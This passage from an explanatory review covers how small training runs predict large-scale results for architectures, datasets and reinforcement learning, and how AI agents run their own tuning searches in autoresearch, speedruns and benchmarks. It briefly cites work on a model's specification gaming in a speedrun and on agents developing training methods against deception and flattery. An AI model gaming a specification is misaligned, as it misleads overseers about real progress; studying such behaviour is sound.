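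Poor tuning can hide a new design's modest advantage at small scale, especially if few of its configurations work well. Gundlach and colleagues accept that some algorithms might do worse at small scale but better at large scale, which would make them very easy to discard. Forethought argues that more compute makes these inventions easier to find because their lead over a well-tuned baseline grows. It suggests that even a badly implemented transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM in a very large run, compared with 1,000 times for a good implementation. Thorough tuning helps at small scale by removing much of the noise that hides a modest lead.

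Tuning also guards against the opposite mistake of adopting an invention whose benefit fades. Wen and colleagues found that many reported advantages of new optimisers came largely from poorly tuned baselines. The real advantages shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters even the best optimisers gave a speedup of only 1.1 times. A comparison at one small size would have overstated their benefit for large models.

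Even with better tuning, experiments on small models can't show the value of an invention that solves a problem small models don't have. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using published recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, six years of improvements to the model and its training procedure gave a gain of only 3.7. They argue that this understates the value of the work, much of which made larger runs possible by preventing unstable training or reducing memory use. The instability of the large GPT-3 model in the μTransfer experiment was one such problem. Patel and Han also tuned little beyond the learning rate, so the 3.7 figure is uncertain.

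Thorough small-scale work therefore addresses only part of the objection. It can show which of two designs has the better scaling curve, and can keep a laboratory from dismissing a good design because the laboratory tuned it badly. It is much less reliable for estimating an invention's value at 10,000 times the compute, and may miss inventions that deal with memory limits or instability in large models.

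### Why a comparison still needs larger runs

No number of small runs can prove that a result holds at large scale. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* by treating a comparison of designs as a causal experiment. Suppose replacing design X with design Y lowers the loss by τ(*n*) in a model of size *n*. Careful tuning and repeated runs can estimate τ precisely at 34 million parameters. To infer τ at, say, 100 billion parameters from that estimate, a laboratory has to assume something about how τ changes with size. König and colleagues conclude that only additional runs at larger scale can verify that assumption.

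Such predictions have worked well for pretraining loss. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. They also cite several failures, especially when researchers changed the training recipe as well as the scale. Smaller models, by definition, lack any ability that appears only above a certain size.

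The held-out models in *Small-Scale Experiments* provide the kind of check König and colleagues ask for. They show that a law fitted at up to 34 million parameters holds at 268 million, an eightfold increase in size and a 64-fold increase in compute, but not that it holds at 100 billion, which is another 370 times larger. A laboratory can reduce the risk by testing its preferred design at a series of increasing sizes and refitting the curve each time. These tests need few configurations if large models are as easy to tune as the team found. However, each test takes much longer than the small runs, and the laboratory must wait for the results before choosing which designs to test at the next size.

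## Choosing training data from small runs

Laboratories also use small runs to decide what to train on, such as which web pages to keep and how much code to mix in. Datasets are harder to compare than architectures, because a lower loss reliably indicates better capabilities only when the training data stays the same.

Because code is repetitive, a model trained on code may have a lower loss on held-out code than a model trained on news articles has on held-out news, even if the code model is less capable. Researchers can test both models on the same text, but then the choice of text affects the result. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting their benchmark scores against their loss on a shared text. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, RedPajama looked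 better when the shared text came from C4, but C4 looked better when the shared text was code in 100 programming languages.

A scaling law fitted to one dataset doesn't solve the problem either. König and colleagues cite several studies in which such laws held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* limits its method to research on models and says that research on data will probably need other techniques.

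Researchers usually compare datasets by how well the trained models do on tasks. But small models can barely do many of the tasks that matter. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets 25% right on average, so if two small models score 25.3% and 24.9%, the difference is almost no evidence of which dataset is better.

### How often a small run picks the better dataset

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small runs lead to the right choice of dataset. The team trained language models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. The datasets included well-known web collections and versions of them with different filters or mixtures. The project trained 1,050 models and took about 820,000 GPU-hours. Because the team trained the largest model on all 25 datasets, they could check whether the dataset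 favored by the small runs was also the best at that size. A laboratory normally can't check this, because it trains its large model only on the dataset it has chosen.

Their measure, decision accuracy, looks at every pair of datasets and checks whether the small and large models agree on the better one:

decision accuracy = (pairs with the same winner at both sizes) / (all pairs).

The 25 datasets make 300 pairs. The true winner in each pair is the dataset whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average score over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three seeds. Guessing would pick the true winner in half of the pairs.

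Ranking the datasets with models of 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, or 240 of the 300. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a run of this size takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. All 25 small runs together take a little over half the compute of one large run, and they can run in parallel. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose steadily with compute. For the same compute, a finished run and part of a run with a larger model gave similar accuracy.

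Some of the 60 wrong choices were probably near ties. For some datasets, the largest models' scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across seeds, so when two datasets have close scores, the wrong one can come out ahead even after averaging three runs.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried using scaling laws to choose between datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a curve for loss against compute and an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. They tested eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same compute. In principle, scaling laws have an advantage because they can predict when one dataset will overtake another as models grow. The simpler method's success suggests that this happened fairly rarely, although many of the measured curves did cross and noise makes real crossings hard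 to identify.

This is only weak evidence against scaling laws for data, because the team trained one configuration at each size and set its hyperparameters by rules of thumb. Better tuning might have improved the fitted curves, since *Small-Scale Experiments* could not detect any scaling law even with four configurations per size.

### Which benchmarks can tell datasets apart

The 80% figure is for the average of ten benchmarks, some of which were much easier to predict than others. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models could predict the better dataset with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions stayed near chance until the researchers used partly trained versions of the target model.

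The probability a small model gives the right answer can be a more sensitive measure than its accuracy. If that probability rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer has 30%, the model's accuracy doesn't change. Magnusson and colleagues found that using this probability gave over 80% decision accuracy on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the target's compute, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters. These included two programming benchmarks on which the small models' accuracy was almost useless. For models closer to the target's size, accuracy became the better guide.

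Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, developed a way to tell in advance which benchmarks will be useful. It compares two quantities:

- signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models trained on different data
- noise = (standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints) / (its average score)

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Suppose the benchmark scores of 25 models range from 30% to 40%, and each model's score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal-to-noise ratio is the range divided by the standard deviation, or 10/0.5 = 20. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points, the ratio would be 4, and many differences between datasets would be smaller than a single model's fluctuations.

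The ratio of the two quantities accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, though neither predicted it well by itself. A laboratory that has kept its checkpoints can measure the noise without extra training. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models with different starting parameters or data orders and found that fluctuations between checkpoints were a good guide to the variation between runs.

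They then tried to improve the ratio. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, keeping only 16 of the subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. In 20 subjects, at least 5% of the questions had errors, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%, but made little difference on most individual benchmarks.

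The largest gains came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which here measures how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer. The table shows how well models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking at 1 billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
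| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74% | 96% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |

The mathematics results are of limited use to a laboratory that wants to know which dataset will make the large model solve more problems. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models, so the last column shows how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict the large models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, and decision accuracy stayed near chance whichever measure they used for the small models. It rose above 80% only when they also judged the large models by the probability of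 the right answer. On the programming benchmarks, however, probabilities from small models did predict which large models would have the higher accuracy.

### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

*DataDecide* used the same hyperparameters for every dataset at a given model size. However, the best learning rate depends on the data, and a laboratory normally tunes its large model for the dataset it chooses. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should look for the dataset that gives the best model after tuning.

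The dataset that does best in a small run can depend on the learning rate. One experiment used a 125-million-parameter model to compare two versions of the web dataset DCLM, one of which had stricter removal of repetitive text. At one common learning rate, the original version gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both.

A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

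−*a*η + *b*η²/2.

The alignment, *a*, is high if the training data pushes the parameters in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The curvature, *b*, determines how quickly a larger step starts to overshoot. Suppose the loss starts at 4.00, dataset X has *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, and dataset Y has *a* = 2 and *b* = 2. (The units are arbitrary.)

| Learning rate | Loss with X | Loss with Y | Better dataset |
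|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.72 | 3.81 | X |
| 0.75 (best for X) | 2.88 | 3.06 | X |
| 1.0 (best for Y) | 3.00 | 3.00 | Tie |
| 1.2 | 3.28 | 3.04 | Y |

After tuning, X is better than Y, with a loss of 2.88 against 3.00. But a laboratory that tested both datasets at a learning rate of 1.2 would choose Y. At a learning rate of 0.1, the squared term is tiny, so the ranking depends almost entirely on alignment, and X has the lower loss.

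Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxy models with a learning rate of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual. These models perform poorly because they learn so slowly, but the researchers only need to rank them.

To test this, the team trained proxies with 70 to 125 million parameters on 23 datasets and compared the resulting dataset rankings with those from models with 774 million and about 1 billion parameters. They tuned the larger models' learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each dataset, and ran more than 20,000 training runs in total. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the 774-million-parameter model was below 0.75. It rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy when the learning rate was below 0.0001. Using a proxy trained at a standard learning rate to choose a dataset could raise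 the large model's loss by more than 0.25 compared with the best dataset.

A low learning rate also made the rankings less dependent on the random seed. The rankings settled early, with a correlation above 0.95 after about 27% of the training steps, so a laboratory could stop these runs well before the end.

The ranking of data mixtures also changed with the learning rate in the large model itself. The team mixed web text that a simple quality filter had rated highly with text it had rated poorly. At a learning rate of 0.003, a 70:30 mixture looked best. After tuning, an equal mixture was best, and the 70:30 mixture's loss was more than 0.05 higher. At learning rates below 0.001, the mixtures ranked in the same order as after tuning.

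However, a low learning rate doesn't guarantee the right choice. In the one-step formula, the largest possible reduction in loss is *a*²/(2*b*), so low curvature can make up for poor alignment. If dataset Y had *b* = 1 instead of 2, its loss after tuning would be 2.00, far lower than X's, but X would still have the lower loss at a learning rate of 0.1. Wang and colleagues' proof that small learning rates preserve the ranking covers only random-feature models, a simplified kind of network, that are wide enough. For language models, their evidence is experimental.

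Those experiments relied mainly on loss on the Pile, a large mixed text collection, and ten of the 23 datasets were made from it. At a low learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. The proxies also got better at predicting most benchmark scores, but a laboratory using the method would still have to choose its validation text carefully. The comparison also suggests that some of *DataDecide*'s winners at 1 billion parameters might have changed if its team had tuned the large models for each dataset.

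### Tasks that small models can't do

Some abilities hardly appear in small models, whatever the data. Lourie and colleagues examined how common this is by reanalysing 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). On 18 of them (39%), the score improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores either stayed flat before jumping, got worse, rose and then fell, or were too noisy to show a trend. The original study had predicted the average over many tasks and left predicting individual tasks to future work.

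The 39% applies to one set of models and tests, so it isn't a fixed share of all tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from *DataDecide* and found that scores on some followed different trends. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the earlier study but improved smoothly in *DataDecide*, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ scores showed no trend in *DataDecide*, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A laboratory can also sometimes choose between datasets without predicting a score, as long as the dataset that does better in small runs also does better in large ones.

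Reasoning is particularly hard to test at small scale. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) tracked models of several sizes as they trained on more data. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the larger models became more accurate, while the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy and drifted downwards. A researcher who looked only at the small model would have concluded that more training made reasoning worse.

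The rBridge method measures how well a small model predicts each token of the reasoning that a much stronger model has written out for each problem. The small model doesn't have to solve the problems itself. If it gives a token probability *p*, that token adds −*w* log *p* to the score, where the weight *w* is higher when the stronger model was more confident about the token. The weighting is meant to make essential steps count more than formatting. Producing the reasoning costs less than $10 per benchmark.

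Koh and colleagues first used the method to rank the 25 *DataDecide* datasets with models of 3.7 to 98 million parameters. The method reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%, and other measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to match it. This test used ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA because even the 1.2-billion-parameter target model was too weak for benchmarks like MATH500.

They tested harder problems by using a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter one. Over six benchmarks, the fitted predictions had the following results:

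| Measure taken from the small model | Share of variation explained | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 3.7 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 49% | 5.2 |
| Loss on the stronger model's reasoning | 87% | 1.5 |
| rBridge | 87% | 1.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from using the stronger model's reasoning as the text to predict, and the weights added little. Predictions for a 32-billion-parameter model were almost as good. In these tests, however, the models were trained on different amounts of data from the same source.

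There is much less evidence on choosing between datasets for hard reasoning tasks. Koh and colleagues fitted the relationship on one dataset and used it to predict how a 7-billion-parameter model would score after training on another. They correctly predicted which of the two datasets would lead to the higher score on each of five benchmarks. Four of the predicted scores were within 1.5 percentage points of the actual scores, but the one for CommonsenseQA was off by 9.7. The result is promising, but it covers only two datasets, so it doesn't show how often the method would pick the better one.

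### Data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Laboratories can also use smaller models to choose the example answers on which they fine-tune a model after the main stage of training. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched for selection rules with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tried seven of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. In the published scores, 17 of the 21 pairs of rules were in the same order at both sizes, a decision accuracy of 81%. The two best rules were the same at both sizes. The two worst differed by 0.16 points in the small model, but in the large one their order reversed and the gap was 5 points. The paper recommends checking the final choice on the larger model.

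Reinforcement learning is harder to predict because the score has a ceiling that differs between training methods. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model the share of problems solved after compute *C* as

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*),

where *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* the steepness of the curve. Suppose two methods both start at 0.20 with *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.60 and takes 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first leads by 0.35 to 0.30. They tie at 5,000, and after 50,000 the second leads by 0.58 to 0.49.

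Khatri and colleagues found such reversals among real methods in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They address the problem by fitting the curve to the early part of a run and comparing the predicted ceilings. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. This worked only for methods that trained stably, and they still had to complete half the run before making the prediction.

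More recent results suggest that the choice of data affects how well the early steps of a run predict the later ones. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then repeated the run with 5,000 programming problems added. They fitted the first 200 steps with both Khatri's curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as Khatri's curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

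Cheng and colleagues also trained a model from another family, Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved where the other got worse. A laboratory that tests reinforcement learning data on one model therefore can't assume the side effects will be the same in another.

Both studies predict the later part of a run from its earlier part, using the same model throughout. There is less evidence on whether results from small models predict those of large ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that small models with a lower loss before reinforcement learning scored higher after the same amount of it, and that this relationship became more consistent as the amount increased. If the relationship also holds for large models, a laboratory could predict part of the result of reinforcement learning from pretraining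 loss, which is much easier to forecast.

The proxy may also need to be good enough to benefit from reinforcement learning. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) tested several small models on different kinds of text, using only about 16 GPU-hours. Training on simple stories clearly raised the scores of models with 360 and 410 million parameters, but a 70-million-parameter model gained almost nothing or got worse on every kind of text. Improvement depended on the model already being fluent, with a perplexity below about 20. A lab testing the stories only on the smallest model would have rejected data that helped the larger ones.

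## AI agents that run their own tuning experiments

In the searches described so far, people wrote the training code, and either a person or a fixed rule chose the runs. AI agents can now write the code and choose the runs. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a code editor and a command line, so it can change a training program, start a run, read the result and decide what to try next.

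### Karpathy's autoresearch

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small and much-copied example, autoresearch, in 2026. It consists of three files. The first prepares the data and measures the validation loss, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the third gives the agent its instructions in plain English. The agent then repeats four steps:

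1. Edit the second file, for example to change the learning rate or add a layer.
2. Train the model, which has about 50 million parameters, for five minutes on one GPU.
3. Keep the edit if the validation loss is lower than before, and undo it otherwise.
4. Return to step 1, until someone stops the program.

Every run lasts five minutes, regardless of how many training steps it completes. An edit can therefore succeed by making each step more useful or by making the steps faster. A larger model completes fewer steps in that time, so the benefit of its size has to outweigh the lost steps.

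Karpathy left an agent running for about two days, and Verdent's *What is autoresearch* puts the number of runs at 700. About 20 of the agent's edits helped. SkyPilot's *Scaling autoresearch* reports that together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by 11%. This result alone doesn't show that the search needed a language model, since an ordinary hyperparameter search might have done as well with 700 runs.

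### A comparison with ordinary search

Ferreira and colleagues compared nine search methods on the same task. They gave each search 24 hours on one GPU and ran each method with three random seeds. Eight methods searched the training script's 14 hyperparameters. The ninth, an agent modelled on Karpathy's, could edit any of the training code.

Four methods use no language model: random search, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES. CMA-ES draws configurations from a normal distribution centred on its current best guess, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that did well. Four others use a language model: the code-editing agent, an agent that only proposes values for the 14 hyperparameters, and two versions of LLAMBO, a form of Bayesian optimisation with a language model as its surrogate.

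Centaur, the team's own method, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, but in 30% of runs the language model sees the centre and shape of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, the five best configurations and the 20 latest results, and can then replace the proposal, which it nearly always did.

The table shows the lowest validation loss each method found, averaged over the seeds, and the share of its runs that ran out of memory. The starting configuration scores about 0.991.

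| Method | Lowest loss | Runs out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as in its original paper | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, software library version | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Agent choosing hyperparameters only | 0.9904 | 1% |

The code-editing agent clearly beat random search but not the other classical methods, which found equally good configurations about four times as fast. Centaur led TPE by only 0.0005, and TPE's results had a standard deviation of 0.0019 across seeds, so the two are effectively tied.

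These results come from Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from Anthropic, the code-editing agent reached 0.9770, matching TPE, and Centaur reached 0.9739. Centaur's lead is clearer with Opus, but three searches are a small sample for judging such slight differences. One of the CMA-ES searches reached 0.9741 without any language model, while another reached only 0.9829.

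In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, a run failed if the model and its batch of data didn't fit in the GPU's memory, which they capped at 80 gigabytes. They conclude that avoiding these failures matters more than trying a wide variety of configurations. TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid them. LLAMBO failed about as often as random search, even though its language model was shown which earlier runs had failed.

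However, each failure ended within 30 seconds, so the roughly 318 failures in a random search took at most 2.7 of its 24 hours. Random search completed about 250 runs, compared with about 280 for TPE, so most of TPE's advantage must have come from choosing better configurations among those that fit in memory. Avoiding failures also wasn't enough to do well. The agent that only chose hyperparameters almost never ran out of memory, but it settled early on a narrow range of configurations and finished last.

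The study did its runs one at a time, so it doesn't show how the methods would compare on many parallel workers, where all but random search would have less feedback to learn from. It also left out Hyperband and other methods that stop weak runs early. Stronger models have since appeared. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, people using the newer Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to speed up a training script as much as people using Opus 4.6 did in eight hours.

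### New designs or new numbers

An agent that only adjusts numerical settings offers little advantage over TPE. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues that agents do more than this. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 10,469 runs in 27 days on the task of recognising collisions in dashcam videos. For each run, they chose one network to extract features from the video, another to process the sequence of frames, a loss function and the training settings. Among the runs Li analysed, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and settings within an architecture explained 6%.

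The 94% figure mostly reflects the task. All of the 100 best runs used the same video network, V-JEPA 2, and 92 of the 100 worst used DINOv3, a network for still images. Any search that tried both would find that architecture matters a lot. The best configurations in Li's random search also used V-JEPA 2. The agents picked from a menu of six feature extractors, five sequence networks and four ways of combining frames, so they could find a good combination of existing parts but could not invent new parts.

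The agents outperformed random search in a direct comparison, but by less than the scores suggest. After 50 runs, their best average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks collisions above other clips, was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. That count excludes more than 7,000 runs the agents had completed by the time Li fixed the last of four bugs. Elsewhere, the paper gives the agents' best score as 0.9245, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

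In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten research codebases, with four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm in each. The agents were free to change anything. Of the 263 submissions that made any change, 141 kept the original learning procedure and changed things such as hyperparameters, training length or model capacity. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example through its loss function or update rule. These submissions averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest, on a scale where 0.1 is the original algorithm's score and 1 is a perfect result.

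Agents set to reason for longer changed the learning procedure in up to 64% of submissions, compared with 8% at the lowest reasoning setting. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from agents working more carefully in general. Most submissions did the kind of tuning that classical methods already do.

Newer models may be moving beyond tuning. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains by cutting the training schedule from 10.5 epochs to between 9 and 9.75, whereas Claude Fable introduced new techniques. People have made deeper contributions to such contests. One example in *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is the Muon optimiser, which cut the training time in a language-model speedrun by 21%.

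### Sixteen GPUs instead of one

With one GPU, an agent spends most of its time waiting for runs to finish. The developers of SkyPilot, a tool for launching jobs on cloud computers, gave Anthropic's Claude Code agent 16 GPUs for an autoresearch session. It submitted about 910 runs in eight hours. About 700 gave valid results, or roughly 90 an hour, compared with about 10 an hour on one GPU. The session cost less than $300, of which about $9 was for the language model.

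Having 16 GPUs also changed how the agent searched. It launched waves of 10 to 13 runs, instead of trying one edit at a time and building on whatever helped, as it would have with one GPU. A wave could cover, for example, every combination of three weight decays and four learning rates, which can reveal settings that work well only together. Another wave tested six network widths and showed that wider networks did better.

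| Runs | Main changes | Loss at the end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | Hyperparameters | 0.981 | 0.022 |
| 200 to 420 | Network width | 0.977 | 0.004 |
| 420 to 560 | Settings for the wider network | 0.975 | 0.002 |
| 560 to 700 | Optimiser | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| 700 to 910 | Combinations of settings | 0.974 | Almost none |

The first 200 runs produced three-quarters of the improvement, the next 500 produced nearly all the rest, and the last 210 added almost nothing. Random search has the same pattern of diminishing returns.

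SkyPilot estimates that one GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach the same loss, which would make the parallel search nine times faster. But the 72 hours come from a simulation, and the speedup equals the ratio of runs per hour, so SkyPilot seems to have assumed that an agent with one GPU would need just as many runs. That agent could learn from every result before choosing the next run, whereas an agent doing 910 runs in waves of 10 to 13 can learn from results only about 70 to 90 times. Without a real search on one GPU, we can't tell whether the agent would have needed fewer runs or got stuck on a poor design that a wave of varied runs would have exposed.

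Some of the later improvement may also come from the hardware. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were faster H200s, which completed more training steps in five minutes. The agent found that identical configurations scored about 0.005 better on an H200. Without being told to, it began to screen ideas on the H100s and confirm the best two or three on the H200s. The 0.975 in the table came from an H200. If the 0.977 before it came from an H100, the faster GPU could explain the whole difference.

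An agent with many GPUs won't necessarily keep them busy. Li's agents had up to 16 GPUs, which spent only about 31% of the available time training. Scheduling gaps, evaluation and feature extraction took up the rest.

Prime Intellect has run much larger tests on the nanoGPT speedrun, in which agents try to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a fixed loss. The agents may change the optimiser, schedules, starting weights and some hyperparameters. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of about 40 GPUs running the whole time. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

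Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes how the company later gave 18 models the same task, with eight GPUs per session. By then the human record was 2,600 steps, and the agents started from a baseline of 3,290. The table, based on figures from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, shows how much of that gap five of the models closed in their best sessions.

| Model | Runs | Days | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed in the end |
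|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 36% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 (in Kimi's own agent software) | 713 | 5.1 | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 19% | 36% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3.7 | 7% | 8% |

The number of runs does not reliably predict the result. GPT-5.6 Sol did more than three times as many runs as Opus 5 but closed less of the gap, so the choice of experiments evidently mattered a great deal. Fable 5 made half its progress after the first day, when it could build on its earlier findings. The comparison is approximate because the sessions differed in length and each row shows the best of several attempts.

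### Whether the gains hold on larger models

SkyPilot's developers didn't test their final configuration on a larger model, and some results suggested it might not transfer. One setting for the end of the learning-rate schedule sometimes improved results on the H100s but consistently worsened them on the H200s, where runs completed only about 8% more steps. The agent also rejected deeper networks partly because they couldn't complete enough steps in five minutes, a limit that wouldn't apply to a longer run.

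Karpathy's session provides more encouraging evidence. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and all of its roughly 20 improvements carried over to a 24-layer model. This evidence is secondhand, and doubling the depth is a small increase compared with scaling up to a frontier run.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to develop training methods against problems such as deception and flattery. Each trial trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

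An improvement seen in a short run can disappear in a longer one, even if the model stays the same size. *AI4AI-Bench* gave agents four hours to test their ideas on a quick measure. The researchers then ran the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the model with a separate evaluator. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the result was worse than the original algorithm's. Some of these agents had presumably seen an improvement on the quick measure that didn't last.

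Tests at larger scale are in preparation. OpenRSI, a benchmark still in preview, includes a task with 18,432 GPU-hours per session. In this task, agents work on a series of language models from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters.

### Luck in the best of many runs

Repeated runs of the same code give slightly different losses, so an agent that tries many edits and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. Suppose none of the edits has any effect, and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of σ. On average, the best of 10 runs will look 1.5σ better than a typical run, the best of 100 will look 2.5σ better, and the best of 1,000 will look 3.2σ better.

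In a real search, some edits help and others do harm. Suppose their true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation τ. The measured gain is the true gain plus noise, so an edit with a measured gain of *g* has an average true gain of

*g* × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The table uses τ = 0.0005 and σ = 0.001 bits per byte and assumes the agent knows the original code's average loss.

| Edits tried once each | Measured gain of the best | Its average true gain |
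|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.0028 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0007 |

Luck makes up four-fifths of the measured gain in every row. Trying more edits finds better ones, but it raises the measured gain by much more than the true gain. A laboratory that runs a thousand experiments in parallel will therefore overestimate its progress more than a laboratory that runs ten, unless it checks the winning edits.

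Repeating runs reduces the problem and can lead to a better choice. With enough compute for 1,000 runs, an agent could test 250 edits four times each and compare the averages. The best edit would then have a true gain of about 0.0010 instead of 0.0007, with a measured gain of 0.0020. Testing every edit once and repeating only the best ones would usually use less compute. To estimate the winning edit's gain fairly, the laboratory has to rerun that edit with new random seeds and count only the new runs. With enough GPUs, these reruns can all happen at once and add at most the length of one run to the elapsed time. The image-classification speedrun takes this precaution by running each solution 200 times to score it.

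Because Autoresearch accepts edits one at a time, a lucky run can also leave the agent with an unusually low loss to beat. The agent may then reject real improvements whose runs have only average luck.

The number of edits an agent keeps is a rough check on how much of its progress is luck. In a test by the software company Red Hat (2026), an agent tried 198 edits, kept 29 and reduced the validation loss by 2.3%. If none of the edits had any effect, the first would have a one-half chance of beating the original score, the second a one-third chance of being the best so far, and so on, which adds up to about five edits kept by luck. The agent kept nearly six times as many, so much of the improvement was probably real, even if some of the 29 edits did nothing.

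### Reinventing a method from a recent paper

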